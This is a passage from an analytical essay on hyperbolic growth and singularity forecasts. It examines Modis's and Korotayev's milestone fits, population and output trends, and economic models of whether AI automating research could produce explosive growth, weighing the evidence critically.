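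At that rate the next whole phase would last only five years, so LePoire suspects that history is about halfway through one large S-curve made up of many smaller ones. If the midpoint came in 2000, technological change would stop accelerating and continue through this century at about the same pace as in the last. However, every date in his scheme is 5 or 15 times a power of ten. He seems to have rounded the dates to fit the pattern, so they can't be evidence for it.

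Akop Nazaretyan expected a threshold around the middle of this century, more profound than the invention of farming or the modern revolution. According to LePoire, Nazaretyan saw it as a test of whether people could control the effects of their technology, so it could turn out well or badly. Korotayev rejects the mid-century date because only one of Nazaretyan's three sources, Panov, had calculated a date, and he got 2004.

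Panov calls the singularity a "crisis of crises". According to LePoire, Panov thinks evolution can't become infinitely fast because resources are limited and new technologies and cultures have to be tried out before anyone knows whether they work. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov argues that how a civilization gets through this crisis shapes what it is like afterwards, including how willing it is to communicate with other civilizations in the galaxy. Harper (2020) adds in *Fresh Look at the Global History* that Panov expects science to shift from discovery to application, with disembodied AI helping to make the remaining discoveries. These claims are hard to test with only one planet to observe.

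### Modis's forecasts

Theodore Modis did make forecasts that people can check. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, assumed that each milestone adds complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next one. He then fitted two curves to these values. One was an exponential, and the other was the slope of a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

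Here x is the number of the milestone, not the year. The constant M sets the height of the curve and α its steepness. The curve is bell-shaped and peaks at x₀. Well before the peak, it is almost exponential.

The exponential version is actually a hyperbola. If complexity is multiplied by a constant factor at each milestone, the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor, as in Panov's formula. Modis's fitted factor is 2.13, and the first gap after the Internet is 13.4 years, so all the gaps from then on add up to about 25 years. The exponential fit therefore has a singularity in about 2020.

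The table shows the dates each curve predicts for the next five milestones after 1995, Modis's date for the Internet. The last column applies Korotayev's formula one gap at a time.

| Milestone after 1995 | Modis, logistic | Modis, exponential | Korotayev's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2011 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2026 |
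| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2027 |

Modis preferred the logistic curve, which peaked around 1990, and gave it a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the exponential. These percentages describe how often random errors alone would produce a fit at least as bad, not the chance that each curve is right. Both are high enough for the curves to be acceptable.

The preference for the logistic curve over the exponential depends mostly on the gap between the 1950 milestone and the next one. This gap is 45 years in Modis's list, compared with 42 on the logistic curve and about 29 on the exponential. The same gap supplies most of the information about Korotayev's date of 2029. Modis had to choose the gap's margin of error arbitrarily, because his recent milestones came from too few sources to calculate one. Four years later, he wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take these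 fits seriously.

Modis's logistic curve is symmetrical in the number of milestones, so it also implies that the gaps between them will eventually lengthen as much as they once shrank, until they last billions of years. He concluded that we are roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe. The milestones seem to be weak evidence for this, because all but the first two of the 28 concern the earth and its inhabitants.

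### How the forecasts turned out

Modis repeatedly reported that the exponential forecast was failing. Modis (2012) wrote that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and that such events were already overdue. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that none of the milestones expected by 2018 had appeared. In his 2024 paper, he still counted none, although the exponential forecast predicted five by then.

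Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, 28 years after the previous one in 1995. His logistic curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 13, so the logistic forecast was closer, but the milestone still came ten years earlier than it predicted.

That result depends on Modis's judgment, since he made the forecasts and also decides what counts as a milestone. Counting smartphones or gene editing would bring the result closer to the exponential, while someone who thought AI hadn't yet changed enough to qualify would still be waiting for the milestone forecast for 2033.

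Adding AI also moved the peak to about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015 using the same conversion from milestone numbers to years that gave 1990 before. The peak therefore moved about 25 years later between papers published 23 years apart. If it keeps moving as fast as time passes, it isn't much use as a forecast, but one revision isn't enough to show that it will. The new fit puts the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after that in 2085–2092.

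Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, says that the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly. In his latest list, the gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Over the whole list, each gap is on average about 45 percent as long as the one before, but the last two are 100 and 61 percent as long. This is some sign of a slowdown, but it rests on only two gaps. The most recent gap is also the shortest, so no measured point lies on the downward side of the bell. Modis calls the method a heuristic and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

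Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline. As cream mixes into coffee, disorder keeps increasing, but complexity rises and then falls, because the pattern is hardest to describe halfway through, when the swirls are most intricate. Modis thinks human society may be near the same halfway point. However, the analogy gives no way to determine how far along society is, and a cup of coffee left to itself is a closed system, while the earth receives energy from the sun. He accepts that his milestones describe an open system and that the relationship between complexity and disorder isn't rigorous in general.

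### The argument with Kurzweil

Modis's milestones supplied much of the evidence in the first chapter of Kurzweil's book, but Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complains that Kurzweil never checked the quality of the data. Modis had added the dates to one source list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added the average of 13 lists as if it were another independent source.

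The main dispute is about how high growth can go before it levels off. Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever and that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that his curves would eventually level off, but thought this was very far away.

Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the stage at which an exponential begins to look explosive. He found the knee at 28 percent of the final ceiling for world population, 10 percent for American oil production and 3 percent for the number of transistors on a chip. He concluded that a quantity grows less than 100-fold after its knee. Kurzweil's trend for supercomputers reaches 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. By this rule, their final limit would be below 6 × 10²⁵ (Modis writes 10²⁵, which is too low), whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more.

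The rule is shaky because, as Modis points out, an exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same percentage everywhere, and where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph. If the population explosion is dated to around 1650 instead of 1950, population was at 8 percent of its ceiling when it began, not 28. When Modis applied the rule to his milestones, it put the midpoint at the fourth future milestone, around 2020. That requires the exponential forecast to hold until then, and he later reported that it hadn't.

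### Why the curves look alike before the turn

The physicist Sergey Kapitsa showed how little one has to change to remove the infinite peak. On a hyperbola, the yearly gain in population is C/(t* − t)². Kapitsa added a constant to the divisor:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²]

The constant τ is a length of time, which he related to the human lifespan. Long before t*, the square of the time left is so large that τ² hardly matters, and population grows almost hyperbolically. At t* the divisor is τ² instead of zero, so the yearly gain reaches a maximum of C/τ² and then declines. Population itself keeps rising and levels off at πC/τ. (Yakovenko's formula for the years after 2000 has a similar term, but he applies it to population itself, so his population peaks and then falls.)

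The table compares Kapitsa's equation with a pure hyperbola that has the same C and t*, taking τ as 45 years.

| Years before t* | Yearly gain, as a share of the hyperbola's | Population, as a share of the hyperbola's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 83% | 94% |
| 45 | 50% | 79% |

A century before the singularity date, the populations given by the two equations differ by only 6 percent. The estimates in the 1960 doomsday paper typically differed from its curve by 7 percent, so nobody could have used them to tell the two equations apart at that point.

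An ordinary logistic curve is easier to distinguish from a hyperbola, since it starts out exponential. LePoire therefore combines the two kinds of growth. If y is the fraction of the final total reached so far, his equation is

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

When y is small, this is approximately ky², the hyperbolic rule. The factor (1 − y)² represents the limit, and for a long time it has almost no effect. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the yearly gain is still 98 percent of what it would be without a limit, and at 5 percent it is about 90 percent. The percentage growth rate peaks at one-third of the ceiling, and the yearly gain peaks at one-half.

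Population provides a rough check. Its percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, at about 3.2 billion people, which implies a ceiling of about 9.6 billion. That is not far from the 10.3 billion peak that the United Nations now projects. The equation is less accurate for the yearly gain. It puts the largest gain at 4.8 billion people, a level reached in the mid-1980s, whereas Modis's own logistic fit to the population figures puts it in 1997.

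But this calculation works only because the growth rate has already peaked. In 1950, the same equation would have been compatible with a ceiling of 10 billion or 100 billion.

### Output and innovation since 1973

World output has also stopped accelerating. On Angus Maddison's figures, it grew by about 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3 percent a year from 1973 to 1998. Growth in income per person fell proportionally more, from about 2.9 to 1.3 percent a year, so slower population growth can't be the whole explanation. Korotayev and Malkov's quadratic hyperbola, with its singularity in 2005, requires growth to rise from about 6 percent a year in 1973 to 12 percent by 1989, but growth slowed over that period.

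It is less clear whether growth has kept slowing since then. Growth from 1950 to 1973 was exceptionally fast, so almost any other period looks slow by comparison. Growth since 1973 has been faster than the 2.1 percent a year that Maddison gives for 1870 to 1913. By Roodman's figures, output grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Population grew by about 1.3 percent a year, so income per person grew by about 2.4 percent, well above the rate for the last quarter of the twentieth century. The two series may not be fully comparable, but the difference is large. Growth seems more likely to have stopped accelerating than to have begun a long decline.

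Innovation is harder to measure. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown includes a 2005 paper by the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who took several thousand events from a chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. This rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. He also found that American patents per person had peaked in 1915. The paper started a debate with Modis and others, and Grinin's *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* describes it as one of the important debates on the pace of technology.

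Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list of events as arbitrary, a fair complaint that also applies to Kurzweil's own charts. A chronology may also omit recent inventions whose importance nobody has recognized yet, which would make innovation seem to decline toward the present.

Dividing by population causes a more basic problem. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000, so the number of innovations per person could have fallen by three-quarters while the total stayed the same. In Kremer's model, technological progress depends on the total number of inventions, because everyone can use all of them. Huebner's ratio is therefore evidence that each person contributes less than before, but it doesn't establish that the world is inventing less.

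Totals give a different picture. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto found that the number of American patents grew exponentially from about 1860 to 2020. LePoire writes in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* that computer power increased about 50 million times in 50 years, which is one doubling every two years on average. Neither figure suggests a general slowdown after 1973. But steady exponential growth isn't hyperbolic, and computing is the field where one would least expect a slowdown.

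The milestone lists that supply the singularity dates also show hardly any sign that evolution as a whole began to slow down in 1973. Korotayev's curves put the next milestone after 1950 about 39 years later on Modis's list and 43 years later on Panov's. The actual gaps are 45 and 41 years.

### What the fitted curve leaves out

A pure hyperbola has no limiting factor. Its growth speeds up at every moment before t*, so a good fit can't be evidence that a slowdown is coming. A limit requires an additional constant, such as Kapitsa's τ or the ceiling in LePoire's equation, and data from long before the turn can't determine that constant's value.

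The pattern has to break before t*, but t* is only the latest possible date for the break and doesn't determine what follows. Growth could level off, reverse, or continue on a slower hyperbola, as Nielsen believes population growth did after its first hyperbola broke down around 500 BC. Harper describes a version by Marc Widdowson in which history is a series of S-curves, each leading into the next, so a slowdown may only be a pause before another acceleration.

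LePoire suggests that resources may determine how close a society gets to t* before it slows down. He imagines a world without fossil fuels, in which the Industrial Revolution begins but lacks the cheap energy to continue. That world's long record up to 1700 could be much the same as ours, so a hyperbola fitted to it would give much the same date.

The case for a slowdown therefore depends on causes outside the equation. Population growth has a good reason to slow, since people have fewer children as they become richer. For technology, LePoire points to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of maintaining the environment. Modis suggests that innovation follows the yearly gain in population about 25 years later, when the additional people have grown up. But while his population curve has already turned down, the fall in his complexity curve is a forecast,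 so the match between them can't confirm that innovation will fall.

If ideas depend on the number of people, a technological explosion would now require a source of new ideas that can grow much faster than the population.

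## Could AI restart hyperbolic growth?

AI is the most obvious source of ideas that could grow much faster than the population. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) popularized the argument that AI could bring back hyperbolic growth. Alexander credits most of the good ideas in the post to a conversation with Paul Christiano, who later debated the historical data with Garfinkel.

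### Turning money into researchers

Alexander starts from Kremer's loop between population and invention. The Industrial Revolution partly made up for the limit on how fast people can have children, because machines let one person do the work of many. But machines couldn't invent anything, so as societies put more of their extra wealth into machines and less into extra people, the number of inventors stopped keeping pace with wealth. Alexander dates the end of accelerating growth to around 1960.

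Unlike tractors, AI could restart hyperbolic growth. If a program can do a researcher's job, more money can once again lead to more researchers. Their discoveries raise output, the extra output pays for more computers to run the program, and growth speeds up until something else runs short.

The program has to do research by itself, though it needn't be much smarter than a person. One reader commented that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. If one AI doubles a researcher's progress, adding a second won't triple it. Hyperbolic growth would resume only if extra money kept buying extra research.

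(Part of the post is too simple. Alexander expects a population that has stopped growing to keep technology growing at a constant rate, whereas on Kremer's preferred numbers progress would gradually fade. He also claims that an ancient Egyptian economist could have projected a singularity in the early twenty-first century, and the surviving data are much too poor to support that.)

The argument about AI doesn't depend on the historical claims. Even if Garfinkel is right that growth jumped once instead of following a hyperbola, a closed loop between output and research could produce hyperbolic growth in the future. That would depend on how strongly research responds to effort.

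### How strong the loop has to be

Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial. Kremer's more general equation, with R in place of population, becomes

dA/dt = cR^λ A^φ

where c is a constant and λ takes the place of Kremer's ψ. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. As before, φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more.

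Suppose first that φ is below 1, that all researchers are human and that their number grows by a steady n percent a year. As in Kremer's model, the growth rate of A then settles at λn/(1 − φ), where the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That is ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. Now suppose instead that AI does the research and that effort rises in proportion to technology, R = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives

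dA/dt = ck^λ A^(λ+φ)

This is the feedback equation from the first section, with b = λ + φ − 1. If λ + φ is above 1, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

Studies usually estimate a single ratio, r = λ/(1 − φ), called the return to research. It is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. If φ is below 1, λ + φ exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

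Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this perhaps the best estimate available. With λ = 1, φ is about −2.1 and λ + φ is about −1.1. Each doubling of technology would then take more than four times as long as the one before, so the loop would keep slowing down.

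The return to research may be higher for AI software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. They also estimate that research effort, including staff and chips, has roughly tripled each year. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, r = ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. With λ = 1, φ is about 0.52 and λ + φ is about 1.52, well above the line.

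In that case, once AI took over all the research, the first doubling of efficiency would take three months and each later one about 70 percent as long as the one before. Efficiency would become infinite after ten months.

| Technology | Efficiency gain per year | r | If AI took over all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | – | 0.32 | growth slows down |
| Initial training of small AI models | 1.5× | 0.37 | growth slows down |
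| Initial training of the largest AI models | 2.5× | 0.83 | growth slows down |
| Initial training, another estimate | 3× | 1.0 | exponential growth |
| All AI software | 3.5× | 1.14 | singularity after 6.5 years |
| All AI software, another estimate | 10× | 2.1 | singularity after 10 months |

(The last column assumes λ = 1 and research effort proportional to algorithmic efficiency.)

These results aren't forecasts. The same equation gives a singularity within a year or none at all, depending on which published estimate is right. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If research effort more than tripled each year, every r for AI in the table is too high.

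The countdown in the last column starts when AI takes over the research, and the equation doesn't determine when that will happen, so the argument doesn't supply a date. It doesn't support the dates between 2026 and 2029 either, because population stopped following the curve behind the best known of them decades ago, and a new feedback loop would follow a new curve with its own t*.

### From research to the whole economy

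Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones laid the foundations for this literature in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the paper treats AI as the latest step in a long history of automation. If AI can automate research, growth could rise or even reach a singularity under certain conditions. But the paper also describes a limit, the Baumol effect. Growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, so the economy might grow only modestly even if machines could do nearly everything.

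Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. That is ten times the average since 1900. Output would double every two to three years, according to his short summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Davidson builds on Roodman's model but relies on an explanation as well as a trend. He argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, labor, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that higher output led to more of each. The demographic transition ended this for labor, and AI that can replace workers would make labor accumulable again. Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

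Erdil and Besiroglu write the argument as a simple equation for output:

Y = AK^β

Here K is all capital, including the computers that run AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to more of it. If research spending rises with output, growth is hyperbolic when

r + β > 1

Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research spending. With r = 0.32, technology eventually improves by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. If β is 1, doubling capital alone doubles output, and the better technology brings the total increase to 2.5-fold. The economy then has more than twice as much to invest, so growth accelerates.

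The American estimate that fell far short in the previous calculation is now enough, and would be for any β above 0.68. This is because research effort no longer rises only with technology but with output, which also grows when the economy builds more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could become explosive without any technological progress. They estimate that hardware that matches the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI on that hardware could do an average American worker's job, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output in AI workers and other capital could grow by more than 30 percent a year. This growth would be exponential, so it would have no singularity date. But if an AI worker cost $150,000, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

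"Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". It warns against confidence in that number because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers, so the estimate applies growth models, though mathematically simple ones, far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

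### What could hold growth back

The Baumol effect is a serious problem for the loop if AI can do most of a researcher's work but not all of it. If a research project has ten equally long steps and AI completes nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of the original time, and further improvement on those nine steps can't shorten it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI development. If two necessary processes use equal computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect such one-sided improvements to cause "growth spurts" that stall once the other process becomes the bottleneck.

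Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many objections don't take seriously the idea of an AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. Such an AI would indeed leave no tenth step for people to do, but the two sides disagree partly about whether anyone will build one. The tenfold limit may also be less restrictive than it sounds, since research ten times as fast would still produce a century of progress in a decade.

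Energy, land and physical capital are harder to multiply than software. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, this scarcity lowers β. With r = 0.32, the loop does not accelerate growth if doubling the capital stock raises output by less than about 60 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. Physical limits rule out a literal singularity, because nothing physical can become infinite, but they could still allow decades of explosive growth.

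Money may run short before energy does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. Five more years at that pace would multiply the stock by about 380. Unless chips become much cheaper, the rest of the economy can't pay for such growth for long. The reply is that better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. An AI company can grow this way for some time even if the wider economy doesn't speed up.

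Experiments may also be a bottleneck. Researchers have to test new algorithms by training models, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to final training runs. If researchers and computing power are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other, a million additional AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. If they are substitutes, more researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

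In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even with enough chips, a thousand researchers may not be able to do in a day what one can do in a thousand days. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in the references of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity after AI has automated research. In the equation, these limits lower λ. Since b equals λ(1 − 1/r), a lower λ makes b smaller but can't make it negative if r stays above 1, so the singularity is delayed but not prevented. With r = 2.1, the singularity is ten months away if λ is 1, twenty months if λ is 0.5, and about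 four years if λ is 0.2.

A minimum duration for experiments would be a stricter limit. If each experiment takes a month and has to wait for the result of the last, only 12 can be run in a year. Growth then can't stay faster than exponential unless each experiment brings a larger percentage improvement than the one before.

Governments could also stop the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections, but think that preventing explosive growth would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, because the incentives to develop AI are strong and falling training costs would let more and more developers build it. Cunningham and colleagues give political barriers more weight. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have canceled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Such opposition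 doesn't require a treaty and could slow the loop considerably where most of the chips are, although it is unlikely to last a century everywhere.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) is based on the idea that if machines were about to take over most production and research, economic statistics should show some signs of it. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, according to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite.

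He proposed six signs to look for:

- capital that can easily replace labor
- faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income going to the owners of capital
- a rising ratio of capital to output
- a rising share of information technology in the capital stock
- more productivity growth that the official accounts miss

He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Researchers at Stanford University now update a version of these tests every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six signs and adds others. It drops two because they are hard to measure. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way: if AI makes each machine much more productive, output may grow faster than capital. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

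| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output; growth of labor productivity; growth of total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

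The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Even the two "strong" results are less impressive than the label suggests, because both continue upward trends that began long before today's AI. The lab compares recent values with 2010 levels, so a trend that merely continues can count as evidence.

Some productivity figures look more promising. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). But five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in labor productivity growth. One good year is weak evidence, and 2.7 percent is still far below 20 percent.

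These tests would probably give little warning, because the lab deliberately tracks direct effects on the economy and leaves out more speculative early signs. If AI were speeding up research inside a few companies, national statistics might not show it for years.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop where it should appear first, in AI research. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating if human labor and training compute stopped growing. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

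1. The return to research, r. They use 1, from algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year.
2. The increase in research effort from each additional point of AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score.
3. The increase in capability from better algorithms. They use 6.5, which means that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

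Nobody has measured the second number properly, so they calculate how large it would have to be. It would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. In early 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. The best available score rose by 16 points in the meantime, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

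The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. Labor is also just one part of research. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one study of model training found, a 9 percent gain in staff productivity adds only about 3 percent to research effort.

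If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. That estimate is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. If productivity had doubled over just the last four of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still speed up AI research noticeably, though not hyperbolically. With a product of 0.56, steady growth in people and chips would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback.

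More computing power can also make progress look self-sustaining when it isn't. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents have become far more valuable. But it also means that research effort is growing faster than before, and if algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) similarly argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, because more contributors work in parallel and share their results. It counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources.

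The Decoder describes a direct test of AI agents by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at roughly $2,500 for each additional 1 percent. METR gave six AI models a recent record to improve on and a budget of up to $10,000, which on that estimate would buy about 4 percent of human progress. The models made only small contributions.

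Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples. Agents that make only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit, can produce a burst of them and then run out, unless better models can also make harder ones.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's estimate is good evidence that the loop is getting stronger, but it doesn't reliably show how far the loop is from the threshold.

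Even if the loop in AI research crossed the threshold, output might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. Alexander's loop also needs broad ones, because output has to rise to pay for more researchers. So far the link between AI and output looks weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

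## What can these models tell us about when advanced AI will arrive?

Measuring the feedback loop in AI research is slow and uncertain. Some writers instead treat the singularity dates from models of population and milestones as dates for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including research.

### From a fitted curve to a date for AI

The inference has five steps:

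1. A hyperbola describes the past growth of population, or of the milestone rate.
2. Growth keeps following that curve until shortly before t*.
3. Whatever is growing depends closely on technological capability.
4. Only advanced AI could produce the enormous growth that the curve requires near t*.
5. The fit gives t* to within a few years.

The first step is reasonable for population between about 1700 and 1960, but doubtful for lists of milestones, because the habits of the people who compile them could produce the same curve.

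The second step has already failed for population, which stopped following its curve decades ago. The evidence from milestones also counts against it. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list requires four new milestones between 1995 and the end of 2026, and Modis counts one.

In the third step, more people once meant more inventors and so better technology. But population growth has been slowing throughout the years in which AI advanced fastest, so population growth and technological progress no longer speed up together.

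The fourth step is the weakest, because none of the fits includes a variable for AI. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated their date from 24 estimates of world population alone. They associated it with overcrowding, but the calculation would be the same if they had associated it with fusion power or a city on Mars.

AI could restart hyperbolic growth by multiplying the number of researchers, but this argument predicts growth from the arrival of AI. We can't determine from the historical growth curve when AI will arrive.

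The fifth step fails even if the other four hold, because the date from Modis's list has a standard error of about 13 years and the fits to population and output give dates ranging from 1979 to 2084.

### Turchin's convergence

Alexey Turchin, who works at a life-extension foundation in Moscow, openly uses the dates as evidence about AI in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021). He argues that there is a 10 percent chance of "Dangerous AI" before 2030, meaning AI that could cause a global catastrophe or help people to cause one. He is looking for the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one.

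One of Turchin's five "partly independent" lines of evidence is that hyperbolic models converge around 2025 to 2030. The others are computer hardware, the performance of neural networks, surveys of experts, and an argument about where in the history of AI research we are likely to find ourselves.

Turchin's table of hyperbolic predictions has four entries. One comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who didn't fit a curve but wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The other three dates are Panov's 2004, the 1960 paper's 2026 and Schmidhuber's 2040, a spread of 36 years. Turchin gets an average of 2030 by updating Panov's date to 2024 and Schmidhuber's to 2036, and using the end of Vinge's range.

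The update to Panov's date shows how AI can be an input to such a calculation. In Panov's formula, each gap is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, so the remaining gaps add up to the most recent gap divided by 1.67.

- With 1830 and 1950 as the last two milestones, the last gap is 120 years and the singularity comes about 72 years after 1950, in 2021.
- With 1991 and 2012, the last gap is 21 years and the singularity comes 12.6 years after 2012, in the middle of 2024.

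Both dates have passed. The second uses a milestone near the start of the neural-network boom, so AI is in the data only because Turchin put it there. If he now added Modis's 2023 milestone for the emergence of AI, the last gap would be 11 years and the predicted date would move to 2029. Repeatedly adding milestones can keep the predicted singularity a few years in the future.

Turchin knows that population stopped following the hyperbolic curve in the 1960s, and he reports Korotayev's view that the singularity dates mark the start of a slowdown. He suggests counting computers together with people, since that total is still growing quickly. But this requires deciding how many phones count as one person, and he doesn't fit a hyperbola to the combined total.

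His 10 percent estimate looks reasonable in hindsight, mostly because of the evidence about hardware and neural networks, which concerns AI directly. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev were less justified in being nearly certain about 2027 to 2029, because they relied on the matching dates.

### Where Kurzweil's dates come from

Ray Kurzweil has long expected computers to match human intelligence in 2029. Korotayev's curve for Modis's milestones gives the same year, which looks like confirmation from a second source.

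Kurzweil got his dates from computing trends. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his date of 2045 rests on a forecast that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars' worth of computing would perform 10²⁶ operations per second. That figure is a threshold on an exponential curve, so the date depends on the threshold chosen. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a threshold ten times higher is reached five years later.

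Korotayev's milestone date for the singularity, 2029, matches Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. This match doesn't confirm either date, because two independent methods can confirm each other only when they estimate the same thing. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, 16 years later than Korotayev's. Korotayev also points out that Kurzweil didn't know the function behind the milestone date.

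### What hyperbolic progress in AI would look like

A better approach is to look for hyperbolic growth in AI itself, which would appear as a doubling time that keeps falling toward zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states this condition in terms of generation time, the time each round of the feedback loop takes. Growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however large the improvement in each round.

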